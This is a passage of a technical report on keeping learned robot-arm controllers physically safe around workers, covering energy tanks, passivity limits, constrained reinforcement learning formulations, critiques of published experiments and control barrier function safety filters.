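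Repeated changes in stiffness can make the arm's oscillations grow. A policy that keeps the arm stiff as it approaches the target and soft as it moves away adds energy on every pass. Without damping, an oscillation of 5 centimetres grows to 9 on the next pass and 17 on the one after. The arm would be stable at either stiffness if that stiffness stayed constant.

To prevent this, the power added by the changing stiffness must not exceed the power that the damper removes:

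$$
\tfrac12 \dot k x^2 \le d v^2 .
$$

With a damping of 80 newton-seconds per metre and a speed of 0.1 metres per second, the damper removes 0.8 watts. At 5 centimetres from the target, the stiffness can then rise by at most 640 newtons per metre each second, so the policy cannot raise it from 300 to 1,000 newtons per metre in a single control step. If the arm is still, the stiffness cannot rise at all.

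Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues (2026) accept this moment-by-moment condition in *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control*. Their controller either slows the rise in stiffness or reduces the stretch of the virtual spring, using only the power available at that instant. While the target stands still, all the power entering the system comes from the user, which they value because it keeps the robot predictable.

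Dinc and colleagues gain some freedom to vary the stiffness by also changing the virtual mass. Lowering the mass while the arm moves removes kinetic energy, which can offset the energy added by raising the stiffness. In tests with people pushing a seven-joint Kinova arm, their method followed the desired stiffness more closely than an energy tank did. Its guarantee assumes an accurate model of the arm and a known contact force, and covers only the motion of the gripper, not that of the elbow. When the arm stands still, there is no kinetic energy to remove, so the stiffness again cannot rise.

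Some designers tolerate a short violation of passivity. In *Constraint-Aware Intent Estimation for Dynamic Human-Robot Object Co-Manipulation* (2024), a robot carrying an object with a person estimates where the person wants to go and stiffens as its confidence in the estimate grows. The paper acknowledges that the robot may lose passivity while stiffening, shows that the added energy is bounded, and reports an experiment in which the stiffening lasted 0.75 seconds. It defends the behaviour as natural for a partner that takes the lead. If a worker's forearm is trapped, however, it matters whether the bound is below 0.32 joules.

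### Energy tanks and limits on flow

The moment-by-moment condition is stricter than passivity requires. *Admittance Control Parameter Adaptation for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) explains that passivity concerns total energy, so a robot that has already dissipated enough may spend some of it later. An energy tank keeps the account. In a simple version, the damper's losses fill the tank and increases in stiffness empty it:

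$$
\dot E = d v^2 - \tfrac12 \dot k x^2, \qquad E_{\min} \le E \le E_{\max} .
$$

Adding this to the rate for $S$ gives $\dot S + \dot E = Fv$, so the arm and its tank together are passive. Suppose the tank holds 1 joule above its minimum. The jump in stiffness from the example uses 0.875 joules and leaves 0.125. If the policy soon outputs another such jump, the controller blocks it and keeps the stiffness constant until the damper has refilled the tank.

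The tank's upper limit matters as much as its lower one. Without it, an arm that dissipates half a watt on average would store 1,800 joules in an hour, enough for about 2,000 such jumps in a row. The 2017 paper warns that a robot with an unlimited tank could remain passive and still show "practically unstable behaviors".

Dinc and colleagues also note that switching the tank on and off can make the arm jitter, that the starting energy and bounds need careful tuning, and that an empty tank blocks changes the task may need. A tank may also account for only some of the robot's movements. The tank in *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (2026), built for carrying objects together with a person, scales only the force that moves the gripper in a straight line. It does not account for the torques that turn the gripper or move the elbow. A designer can let the person's work recharge this tank, but this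 option is off by default. When it is on, a worker who pushes the arm adds energy that the arm can use later. *Interactive Force-Impedance Control* (2025) instead connects tanks to both the contact with the person and the controller, and adjusts the controller's output when either stops being passive.

A tank limits how much energy the controller can release, but not how quickly. If 0.875 joules leave the tank in 0.02 seconds, the flow is 44 watts. A flow limit of 0.5 watts spreads the same energy over 1.75 seconds. If the policy's action would draw power $P$ exceeding the limit $P_{\max}$, the controller can enforce the limit by multiplying the command by $P_{\max}/P$.

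A limit on the rate of energy flow is better understood as a separate safety limit than as a condition for passivity, because the passivity inequality restricts only the amount of energy. Zanella and colleagues write that any finite amount of energy in the tank formally guarantees passivity, and they present power limits as a way to prevent sudden, hazardous motions. Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, hold instead that a robot needs a flow limit to be passive.

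### How a passive arm can injure someone

Zanella and colleagues say that passivity is often wrongly equated with safety. Suppose the arm has a tank of 6 joules and no flow limit. If the controller turns all of that energy into motion, the arm reaches about 1.5 metres per second. At that speed, the spring model gives a peak force of about 690 newtons on a forearm trapped against the table edge. This is more than four times the 160-newton limit, even though the arm remains passive throughout.

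An energy tank does not limit steady pressing either. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a target 20 centimetres beyond the trapped forearm, the gripper presses with 200 newtons and draws no energy from it. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) states that the passivity constraint prevents high-impact forces, but it does so only if the stored energy is small enough.

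A designer can use the tank for safety by filling it at the start with less energy than the body part may absorb. According to Zanella and colleagues, this works directly if the tank never refills. One controller that does refill its tank sets the starting level at the safe limit minus the energy in the springs of constant stiffness. For the trapped forearm, the limit is 0.32 joules, but even at the lowest stiffness, 300 newtons per metre, a spring holds 0.375 joules when the gripper is 5 centimetres from its target. The target would have to stay within 4.6 centimetres of the gripper, and at that distance no energy would be left for making the arm stiffer.

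A tank that is too small may stop the arm before the task is done. Zanella and colleagues note that regulating the flow makes the tank's size less critical, though one recent tank design can strictly cap energy or power, but not both at once.

### A learned policy with energy limits

Zhang, Solak and colleagues tested how energy limits and learning work together. A Franka Panda arm had to find its way out of a maze by touching the walls, without vision. The simulated maze also contained three movable balls. At each step, the policy received the gripper's position and the forces and torques on it. It output a displacement of up to 3 centimetres in each of two directions, and two stiffness values between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre, one along the motion and one across it. The reward penalised distance from the exit and hard collisions, and gave a bonus for getting out.

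All the policies had to keep the contact force below 40 newtons. Some also had a budget constraint, which they broke when the energy tank reached its lower bound, and some had a flow constraint, which limited how fast they could drain the tank. In this design, the tank supplies the energy for all the work of the virtual spring, not only for increases in stiffness. During training, an episode ended as soon as the policy broke any constraint. A second neural network, first trained on 40,000 recorded steps that included 1,363 violations, estimated the risk of each action, and a recovery policy took over when the estimated risk was high.

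The researchers compared four combinations of training and filtering:

| | No filter when the policy runs | Filter that enforces budget and flow |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without energy constraints | passivity-agnostic | passivity-filtered |
| Trained with energy constraints | passivity-aware | passivity-ensured |

The filter scales down commands that would exceed the flow limit and stops the stiffness from rising when the tank is empty. In training with different budgets and flow limits, repeated with ten random seeds (starting points for the algorithm's random choices), tighter limits generally led to fewer successes. Flow limits held back learning more than budgets did because they prevented the large stiffness changes that helped the arm explore. With a flow limit, however, the policies no longer broke the force constraint.

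The researchers then tested four kinds of policy without the filter, each under the constraints of its own training, for 100 episodes with each of three seeds:

| Energy constraints in training | Mean success rate | Standard deviation over three seeds | Violations in 300 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | None |
| Budget of 8 J | 99.3% | 0.9 | 2 of the force limit |
| Budget of 4 J | 91.3% | 3.9 | 26 of the budget |
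| Budget of 8 J and flow limit of 0.7 W | 62% | 40.1 | 7 of the budget |

The perfect score in the first row comes from tests that ignored energy. The last row's mean of 62% and standard deviation of 40.1 are possible only if one of the three policies succeeded in fewer than 10 of its 100 episodes. Since only seven episodes broke the budget and none broke the flow limit, more than 100 of the 300 must have failed without breaking any constraint, most likely because the arm got stuck. Training once with these settings could therefore produce a good policy or one that almost always fails.

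In another simulated test, all four kinds of policy ran with an energy budget of 6 joules and a flow limit of 0.5 watts. Without the filter, the policy trained without energy constraints performed worst and consistently broke the flow limit. With the filter, no policy could break an energy limit, and the policy trained without energy constraints succeeded in every run, as did the one trained with a 4-joule budget. The policy trained with an 8-joule budget broke the force limit twice.

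So once the filter was on, energy-aware training was not necessary for success in this maze. It did reduce energy consumption. The policy trained without energy constraints emptied its tank fastest, and the one trained with 4 joules used the least. Zhang, Solak and colleagues expect the lower consumption to matter in harder mazes, where a policy might run out of energy before reaching the exit.

None of the policies had been trained with a flow limit as strict as 0.5 watts, so their violations without the filter are partly due to limits they hadn't been trained under. The 26 and 7 violations in the table are better evidence that training a policy under a limit doesn't guarantee that it will stay within that limit.

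The best policy of each kind ran three times on a real Franka Panda with the filter on. The paper reports that the arm finished every run within its force and energy limits, but it also describes the policy trained without energy constraints failing at a turn in the maze. Three runs are weak evidence in any case, since a policy that fails in three runs out of ten has about a one-in-three chance of completing three in a row.

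No person took part in any of these experiments. Unlike a person, a maze wall cannot tense up, react late or add energy when it is pushed, so the study doesn't test the assumption about people that passivity depends on. The energy budgets were also too large to protect a body part by themselves. Even the smallest, 4 joules, is more than 12 times the limit for a clamped forearm.

### Learned Lyapunov functions

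Some researchers have the learning algorithm search for both a policy and a Lyapunov function $V$. Typically, a second neural network represents $V$, and training adjusts it until $V$ is positive away from the target and falls at all the states sampled so far. According to Zhang, Dai and colleagues, a valid Lyapunov function certifies that the motion converges or stays bounded. It can also imply safety if the safe states are those where $V$ is below some level, because the motion cannot leave that region. For example, if $V$ is the arm's energy and the level is 0.32 joules, an arm that starts below that level and receives no energy from outside will stay below it.

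The difficult step is going from sampled states to all states. Suppose no state is farther than a distance $r$ from a sample, and the rate of $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then $V$ certainly falls everywhere if, at every sample,

$$
\dot V \le -Lr .
$$

This can't hold at the target, where the rate is zero, so a proof usually leaves out a small region around it. The number of samples is a greater obstacle. Seven joint angles and seven joint speeds make 14 numbers, and a grid with ten values for each has 10¹⁴ points. Checking only a few million states during training tests $V$ but doesn't prove that it meets the condition.

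Even a complete proof applies only to the equations it is based on. If the model represents the worker's hand as a spring with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, the proof does not cover a worker who grips harder. A learned $V$ may also conflict with a control barrier function when the action that keeps the arm away from the worker makes $V$ rise.

### Robots that have to balance

An arm bolted to a table can usually respond to a fault by cutting power and applying its brakes, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), although their makers say they know of no case in which one has seriously hurt or killed someone.

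The energies are far larger than the arm's. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, gravity can release about 700 joules as it falls. The fall satisfies the passivity inequality because the energy was stored in the robot's height from the start. A tank that restricts the motors would not limit the energy of the fall. Speed and separation monitoring relies on the robot being able to stop before a person reaches it, so for a balancing robot the separation distance would also have to cover the area where it might land.

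Manufacturers approach balance differently. Mint describes a 176-pound two-legged robot from Neura Robotics that first tries to regain its balance after a fault, such as a knee joint that stops responding. If it can't, it is supposed to collapse onto itself, according to the company's founder. Dexmate mounts its robot's arms on a wheeled base that contains the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of mass low.

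Existing safety standards leave a gap here. According to the proposal for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial settings.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. It defines a robot with "actively controlled stability" as one that needs active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. The draft covers legged, wheeled and other balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A planned second part will cover integrating them into applications. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

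ZDNet Korea's *Humanoid Safety Standards in the Making* (2026, in Korean) quotes Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade group. She says the project received formal approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, with publication planned for around May 2028.

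## Writing the limits into the learning problem

The learning algorithm still receives only a reward, so the limits on speed, distance, force and energy do not affect what the arm learns until the designer adds them to the problem that the algorithm solves. The standard's 140-newton limit for pressing on a hand, for example, can become a penalty subtracted from the reward, a limit on an average, a cap on the probability of exceeding 140 newtons, or a rule that applies at every step. Some of these versions allow a policy that very occasionally hits the hand with several times the permitted force.

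### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the states, actions, transitions and reward of the ordinary learning problem and adds a cost $c$, a second number that scores harm at each step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the cost its own discount factor $\gamma_c$ and a threshold, here called the budget $b$. The algorithm then has to solve

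$$
\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_c^{k}\, c(s_k, a_k)\right] \le b .
$$

The constraint rules out any policy that exceeds the budget, however much reward it collects. At the workstation, the cost could be 1 for each step in which the force on the hand exceeds its limit, or the number of newtons above that limit. Bruises and burns can have separate costs and budgets, so that avoiding one does not make up for causing the other.

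The budget also has to be achievable, so the cost, like the earlier energy condition, should measure only what the robot contributes.

Handovers vary even under a fixed policy because the worker moves differently each time. Forms of constraint differ mainly in how they treat this variation.

### A penalty in the reward

The simplest approach leaves the problem unconstrained and subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight $w$:

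$$
\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma^{k}\big(r(s_k,a_k) - w\,c(s_k,a_k)\big)\right].
$$

The fast policy from the start of the report earns 7 points and hits the wrist hard in one handover out of fifty. The careful policy earns 5 and, we assume, never hits it. If each hard hit subtracts $w$ points, the fast policy scores $7 - 0.02w$ on average, so training favours the careful one only if $w$ is above 100.

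The designer cannot calculate that figure without knowing how often the fast policy causes a collision and how much each policy earns. The figure also changes when the rest of the reward does. If a better gripper lets the fast policy earn 8 points, the weight has to exceed 150, and a weight of 120 that used to produce a careful robot would now produce a fast one. A penalty offers no guarantee during or after training, but any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it.

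### A budget for the average

The CMDP lets the designer state the acceptable amount of harm and leaves the weight to the algorithm. Lagrangian methods do this by treating the weight as a variable, the multiplier λ:

$$
\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big).
$$

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ. λ rises in proportion to the excess when the measured cost is above the budget, and falls when the cost is below the budget.

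Suppose the budget is one hard hit per thousand handovers, λ starts at zero, and each update adds 500 times the excess to λ. While the robot uses the fast policy, λ rises by 9.5 per update, so it passes 100 after 11 updates and the robot switches to the careful policy. λ then falls by 0.5 per update until it drops below 100 and the robot switches back. From then on, the robot uses the fast policy in about one update out of twenty. It meets the budget on average over training, but at any moment it is using a policy with which it makes a hard hit either once in fifty handovers or never. Real algorithms change the policy gradually, which makes the swings less abrupt.

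Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), published in 2017, deals with the budget inside each update. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, describe it as an extension of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that changes the policy only a little at a time. From recent attempts, CPO estimates how a change Δ in the policy's parameters would affect the reward (with slope $g$) and the cost (with slope $h$). It then solves

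$$
\max_{\Delta}\; g^{\top}\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) + h^{\top}\Delta \le b, \qquad D(\Delta) \le D_{\max},
$$

where $D$ measures how much the robot's behaviour would change. If no small change brings the cost within the budget, CPO reduces the cost and ignores the reward for that update. The slopes are estimates from a limited number of attempts and hold only near the current policy, so the true cost can still end up above the budget.

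In their overview of algorithms, Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee, during training or after convergence, for CPO or for the Lagrangian versions of TRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another widely used algorithm. They do list a guarantee after convergence for several other methods that address the same problem.

### What the average hides

Suppose one policy exceeds the force limit by 5 newtons in one handover out of ten, and another exceeds it by 500 newtons in one out of a thousand. Both average 0.5 newtons of excess force per handover, so a constraint on the expected cost treats them as equally safe, although the first may cause a little extra pain and the second could cause a serious injury.

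A limit on the average number of hard hits also allows a policy to take risks at random. If the limit is one hard hit per thousand handovers, the best policy in the earlier example picks the fast motion at random in 5% of handovers and the careful one in the rest. It earns 5.1 points on average, compared with 5 for the careful policy, and its rate of hard hits is exactly at the limit.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the resulting spread with a toy problem in which one action earns a point of reward and does a point of damage, and the other does neither. If the damage must never exceed 5, the best policy takes the harmful action five times and then stops, so the damage is 5 in every episode. If only the average must stay at 5, the best policy takes the harmful action with probability 5/6 each time. About 17% of episodes then have no damage, and about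 13% have more than 10 points.

Discounting adds a further distortion by shrinking later violations. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a violation at step 300 counts for about 5% of its actual size. If the policy chooses 60 actions per second, step 300 comes five seconds into the handover, when the careful policy brings the gripper to the hand. A budget of 0.5 newtons would then permit an average excess of about 10 newtons at the moment of contact. Because a handover has a last step, the designer can avoid this by setting $\gamma_c$ to 1.

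### A cap on the probability of harm

A chance constraint limits how often anything goes wrong. The joint version covers the whole episode:

$$
P_{\pi}\big(s_k \text{ is unsafe for at least one } k \le K\big) \le \delta .
$$

Here δ is the accepted risk per handover. With δ at 1%, the constraint rejects the policy that exceeds the limit by 5 newtons in one handover out of ten and accepts the one that exceeds it by 500 newtons in one out of a thousand. It ranks the two in the wrong order because it doesn't account for the severity of a violation. It suits a harm that is about equally bad each time, such as the edge of the bracket touching a hand.

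The designer also has to allow for repetition. At a violation rate of 0.2% per handover, the chance of at least one violation in 500 handovers is

$$
1 - 0.998^{500} \approx 63\% ,
$$

if the handovers are independent. To keep that chance at 1%, the rate per handover would have to be about one in 50,000.

Probabilities are hard to optimise directly, so many algorithms constrain the expected number of unsafe steps instead. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, without discounting, the expected total cost is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step. A policy that stays within a CMDP budget of δ therefore satisfies the chance constraint, though often with a wide margin. For example, if a bad contact typically lasts 20 steps, a budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per handover allows a bad contact in about one in 2,000 handovers, while the chance constraint allows one in 100.

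With discounting, the substitution can fail in the other direction, and Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) calculate by how much in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. By their formula, a target of 1% over 300 steps with a discount factor of 0.99 guarantees only that the probability stays below about 6.4%, unless the designer tightens the budget. They still used the discounted count in their experiments because it worked better in practice. The direct version tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal was too sparse.

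### A bound on the worst tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst cases, for example the worst 1% of handovers. If $C$ is the total cost of a handover and α is 0.99, the constraint reads

$$
\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max(C - \nu,\, 0)\big]\right\} \le b .
$$

At the minimum, ν is the value at which the worst 1% of cases begins, and the second term adds the average amount by which those cases exceed it. The table shows each measure for the two policies above.

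| Measure of excess force | 5 N in one handover out of 10 | 500 N in one out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all handovers | 0.5 N | 0.5 N |
| Probability of any excess | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average of the worst 10% | 5 N | 5 N |
| Average of the worst 1% | 5 N | 50 N |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | 5 N | 500 N |

CVaR can therefore rank the policies correctly, but only if the tail is narrow enough. It still does not distinguish them when computed over the worst 10% of outcomes.

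Sootla and colleagues explain that a Lagrangian method can handle this constraint too. The algorithm adjusts ν along with the policy and raises λ when the tail cost is too high. As before, λ rises only after the robot has exceeded the limit, so the method offers no protection during training. Estimating a narrow tail also requires a lot of data, since 1,000 simulated handovers contain on average one from the worst 0.1%. If the simulated worker never makes a sudden grab, the calculated tail will not include the contacts it would cause.

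Zhang, Dai and colleagues suggest chance constraints and risk-aware limits to reduce rare but damaging force spikes. A risk-aware limit such as conditional value at risk (CVaR) seems better for this purpose, because a chance constraint would treat exceeding the force limit by 500 newtons the same as exceeding it by 5.

### A condition at every step

The strictest form requires the cost to stay below a threshold ξ at each step with certainty:

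$$
P_{\pi}\big(c(s_k, a_k) \le \xi\big) = 1 \quad \text{for every } k .
$$

This matches how the earlier sections stated the limits on speed, energy and separation distance. Wachi and colleagues also describe a weaker version that limits only the expected cost at each step. The two are easy to confuse, but with a threshold of 0.5 newtons, the weaker version would again accept 500 newtons in one handover out of a thousand.

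Most of the every-step methods that Wachi and colleagues review guarantee safety both during and after training. But according to Sootla and colleagues, these methods often rely on strong assumptions, such as partial knowledge of how the system behaves or a safe policy to start from. Stricter constraints also usually reduce the reward.

Between an average budget and an every-step limit lies a budget that no single episode may exceed. Sauté RL, whose name is short for "safety augmented", achieves this by state augmentation. The remaining budget $z$ becomes part of the state that the policy receives:

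$$
z_0 = b, \qquad z_{k+1} = \frac{z_k - c(s_k, a_k)}{\gamma_c} .
$$

Once $z$ falls below zero, a large fixed penalty replaces the normal reward at every step. The policy can therefore learn to be careful when little of the budget is left. The new problem has no separate constraint, so any standard algorithm can solve it. One policy can also learn to work with different starting budgets.

At the workstation, this form suits the strain on the worker's shoulder. With $\gamma_c = 1$ and a shift budget of 15,000 newton-seconds, 700 pulls of 20 newton-seconds leave 1,000 newton-seconds. If the system carries $z$ over from one handover to the next, the policy can respond by releasing parts at a lighter pull. The budget is invented for this example because no accepted limit exists.

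Sauté RL guarantees certainty only for an ideal problem with an infinite penalty. Sootla and colleagues use a finite penalty in practice and describe the result as an approximation. Wachi and colleagues list the method as safe after convergence but not during training. A budget also does not control how the harm is distributed, so a policy can use all of it in one hard contact. Limiting the force of a single blow therefore still requires a condition at every step.

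### A test of penalties against constraints

The experiment closest to the workstation uses a penalty. In *ContactRL*, a simulated UR3e arm reaches for a small object on a person's palm. Mulkana and colleagues subtract the distance to the hand from the reward until contact, and at contact add

$$
500 + w_s\,(50 - F)
$$

points, where $F$ is the contact force in newtons and 50 newtons is the limit. A further term is meant to penalise abrupt changes between steps, although the printed formula adds it with a plus sign. The last term favours large steps far from the hand and small ones near it.

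The paper lists separate formulas for forces above and below the limit, but both simplify to the expression above. Going from 49 to 51 newtons therefore lowers the reward by the same amount as going from 9 to 11. With the final weight of 2, a contact at 10 newtons earns 580 points and one at 100 newtons earns 400. Because the discount factor is 0.99, arriving ten steps earlier is worth about as much as reducing the force by 28 newtons.

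Even so, the full set of terms reduced the simulated violation rate to the 0.2% mentioned earlier. Mulkana and colleagues had used soft actor-critic (SAC) for this policy, which they then compared with CPO and a Lagrangian version of SAC.

| | ContactRL | CPO | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 87.17% | 33.33% | 55.60% |
| Average time | 0.50 s | 0.35 s | 1.08 s |
| Average contact force | 9.9 N | 6.1 N | 14.8 N |
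| Number of violations | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Reported violation rate | 0.20% | 2.41% | 0.20% |

CPO had the lowest average force but the most violations, so the average was misleading here as well. ContactRL was clearly more successful at the task than CPO or SAC-Lagrangian, but it and SAC-Lagrangian had one violation each, too few to show which is safer. A policy that often fails to reach the hand also has fewer chances to press on it.

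Some of the paper's figures do not agree. The abstract gives a success rate of 87.7% instead of 87.17%. The paper describes 1,000 test episodes, so one violation would be 0.1% and seven would be 0.7%. The difference matters over a working day, because at 0.1% the chance of at least one violation in 500 handovers is 39% instead of 63%.

The comparison does not show that penalties are better than constraints in general. Mulkana and colleagues chose their weights by testing five variants, but they report neither cost budgets nor similar tuning for the two constrained methods. Mestres and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without dropping too low. With the right weight, PPO with a penalty was about as safe and successful as their constrained method, but they found it unclear how to choose that weight beforehand. The main advantage of a constraint may therefore be that the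 designer can state a limit in physical units instead of searching for a weight.

The trials on the real arm covered 12 people, five objects and two hand positions. All forces stayed below 10 newtons, and in 95% of trials they stayed below 7 newtons. Participants were told to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot complete the pickup. In separate tests of the arm's accuracy, half of 30 reaches ended more than a centimetre from the target. The statistical analysis of how the objects affected the force appears to cover only eight people, judging by its degrees of freedom, and there is no explanation of what happened to the other four.

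### Whether a 0.30-joule cap keeps the force below 50 newtons

During these trials, a safety filter also limited the arm's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules. Mulkana and colleagues claim that this guarantees a contact force of at most 50 newtons. They argue that the force depends on how quickly momentum changes, so limiting energy limits the force. However, the force also depends on the mass of the hand and the stiffness of its tissue, which their condition omits.

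The filter assumes a mass of 0.93 kilograms, so 0.30 joules corresponds to a speed of 0.803 metres per second. With the standard's values for the hand, 0.6 kilograms and 75 newtons per millimetre, the reduced mass is 0.365 kilograms. The spring model used for the contact limits then gives

$$
F = 0.803 \times \sqrt{75\,000 \times 0.365} \approx 133 \text{ N} .
$$

If the hand is trapped against a table, all 0.30 joules go into the tissue and the force reaches about 212 newtons. The cap therefore meets the standard's 280-newton limit for a brief impact on a free hand, but not the 140-newton limit for a trapped one, and it allows forces above the study's own limit in both cases. Keeping the force to 50 newtons in this model would require a cap of about 0.042 joules for a free hand and 0.017 for a trapped one.

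The low forces in the trials are consistent with this calculation. In the same model, 10 newtons corresponds to a contact speed of about 0.06 metres per second, so the arm probably touched most palms far more slowly than the cap allowed. The policy kept contact forces low with these participants, but the trials hardly tested whether the cap would protect someone if the policy failed.

The mass of 0.93 kilograms also looks too low. The paper attributes it to the arm and gripper together but gives no derivation. A gripper of this type weighs roughly 0.9 kilograms alone, so the figure may leave out the arm's effective mass. If the true value were 3 kilograms, the filter would calculate a kinetic energy of 0.30 joules at 0.803 metres per second when the actual energy was 0.97 joules. The predicted force on a free hand would rise only from 133 to 156 newtons, because the hand's small mass limits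 it. For a trapped hand, it would rise from 212 to 381 newtons.

### Staying within a budget during training

If a robot keeps learning on the job, the limits also have to hold during training. Two papers from 2026 extend the guarantees for this period.

Mestres and colleagues choose each update so that a policy within the limit stays close to it or inside it. If $V_0$ is the negative of the expected reward and $V_1$ is the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit, the change ξ in the policy's parameters solves

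$$
\min_{\xi}\; \tfrac12 \lVert \xi + \nabla V_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha V_1 + \nabla V_1^{\top}\xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert \xi \rVert^2 \le 0 .
$$

The solution is as close as possible to the change that would raise the reward fastest. The parameter α determines how much of the remaining margin one update may use, and β restrains large updates. Earlier proofs for this method covered only expected costs and required unbiased estimates. The new proofs also cover chance constraints and the biased estimates that PPO produces. With high probability, any violation during training stays below a bound that depends on this bias and on the number of attempts per update.

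To estimate how often a chance constraint is broken to within 0.1 percentage points, with 99% confidence over 1,000 updates, the formula requires about 26 million handovers per update. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet this condition and some others. Their policies for a humanoid and a small drone still broke the limits less often than the theory allows. Over five training runs on the squatting task, their method was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. None of the tasks involved contact with people.

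Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from an approximate model of how the robot moves and draw many versions of it that are consistent with the data so far. A new policy must meet a slightly tightened budget in every version before the robot tries it. As the robot collects data, the versions become more alike and the algorithm can allow less conservative policies. The method needs an initial model good enough to identify at least one safe policy, because no policy can be certified without prior knowledge.

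With enough sampled versions, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode with high probability. The proof relies on Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that estimate their own uncertainty. In a hardware test, a remote-controlled race car learned to drive around a stack of tyres, starting from recordings of earlier drives. The test used an ensemble of neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, and the car stayed within its cost budget over three training runs. A version that checked only the ensemble's average prediction had higher costs.

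For the workstation, this is an advance over algorithms that may ignore the budget until training ends, but the guarantee still covers only an average. With a budget of 0.5 newtons, it would allow a 500-newton excess in one handover out of a thousand. The method also assumes that the system follows one unknown but fixed rule, with normally distributed random disturbances. A worker who changes habits or suddenly grabs for a part does not fit that assumption well. Vignola and colleagues leave limits that hold at every step to future work.

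### Which form to use at the workstation

The worker needs different kinds of protection from different harms, so it makes sense to use several forms in the same learning problem.

| What the designer wants to limit | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, energy and force at contact; distance to the face | Condition at every step | A single violation can injure |
| Pulling load on the shoulder over a shift | Budget for each shift, carried in the state | The harm depends on the total |
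| Contact between a sharp edge and a hand | Chance constraint, converted from a rate per shift | Any such contact is serious |
| Excess force after the camera misjudges the hand's position | CVaR over the worst 0.1% or less | Severity varies, and the rare cases matter most |
| Dropped parts and unnecessary stops | Expected cost | Each is minor, so the average is informative |
| Jerky motion and awkward reaches | Penalty in the reward | No accepted threshold exists |

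Designers may choose the weaker forms for convenience. Wachi and colleagues note that the common software libraries mostly implement expected budgets and budgets that no episode may exceed, rather than limits that apply at every step. A designer who uses such a library for the 140-newton limit gets an algorithm that solves a different problem, even if the number in the code is correct.

Training is not enough to enforce the every-step limits in the first row, even when they are written in the right form. The policy is a neural network trained with a limited number of simulated workers, and it may respond badly to a hand position that was not in its training. The limits therefore have to apply to each action as the arm carries it out, whatever the policy has learned.

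## Enforcing the limits on every action

A policy that never broke a limit in testing may still break one later. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, points out that a system can fail after a million successes, and that published demonstrations usually rest on ten to a hundred trials. Even after 1,000 test handovers without a violation, the true violation rate could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Penalties during training make dangerous actions rarer, but the policy can still take them, and Kim calls such systems "safety-informed" rather than safe.

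A safety filter checks each action before it reaches the arm, passes it on if it meets the limits, and otherwise alters or replaces it. The filter's guarantee holds regardless of the policy's quality, but it depends on a model of the arm, a measurement of the person and, above all, a safe action to replace the dangerous one. Designers have found that safe action by solving a small optimisation problem, redefining what the policy's outputs mean, or keeping a verified braking motion in reserve.

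### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h$ is non-negative on the safe states and negative on the others. For the workstation, $h$ is the distance between the gripper and the worker minus the smallest distance allowed. The filter must keep $h$ at or above zero.

Older conditions of this kind did not let $h$ fall at all, so the arm could never have approached the worker. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey a more permissive version, in which $h$ may fall, but ever more slowly as it nears zero. In its simplest form, with a rate constant α, the condition is

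$$
\dot h \ge -\alpha h .
$$

It guarantees that $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a spare distance that starts positive stays positive. If $u$ is the gripper's speed towards the worker and $v_h$ the worker's speed towards the gripper, the spare distance shrinks at $u + v_h$, and the condition becomes a speed limit:

$$
u \le \alpha h - v_h .
$$

With 0.5 metres to spare and α at 2 per second, the gap between the worker and the gripper may shrink by at most 1.0 metre per second. If the worker is approaching at 1.6 metres per second, the gripper has to retreat at 0.6 metres per second or faster.

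| Spare distance | Permitted closing speed | Gripper, worker still | Gripper, worker approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m | 2.6 m/s | up to 2.6 m/s forwards | up to 1.0 m/s forwards |
| 0.8 m | 1.6 m/s | up to 1.6 m/s forwards | no advance |
| 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | up to 1.0 m/s forwards | retreat at 0.6 m/s |
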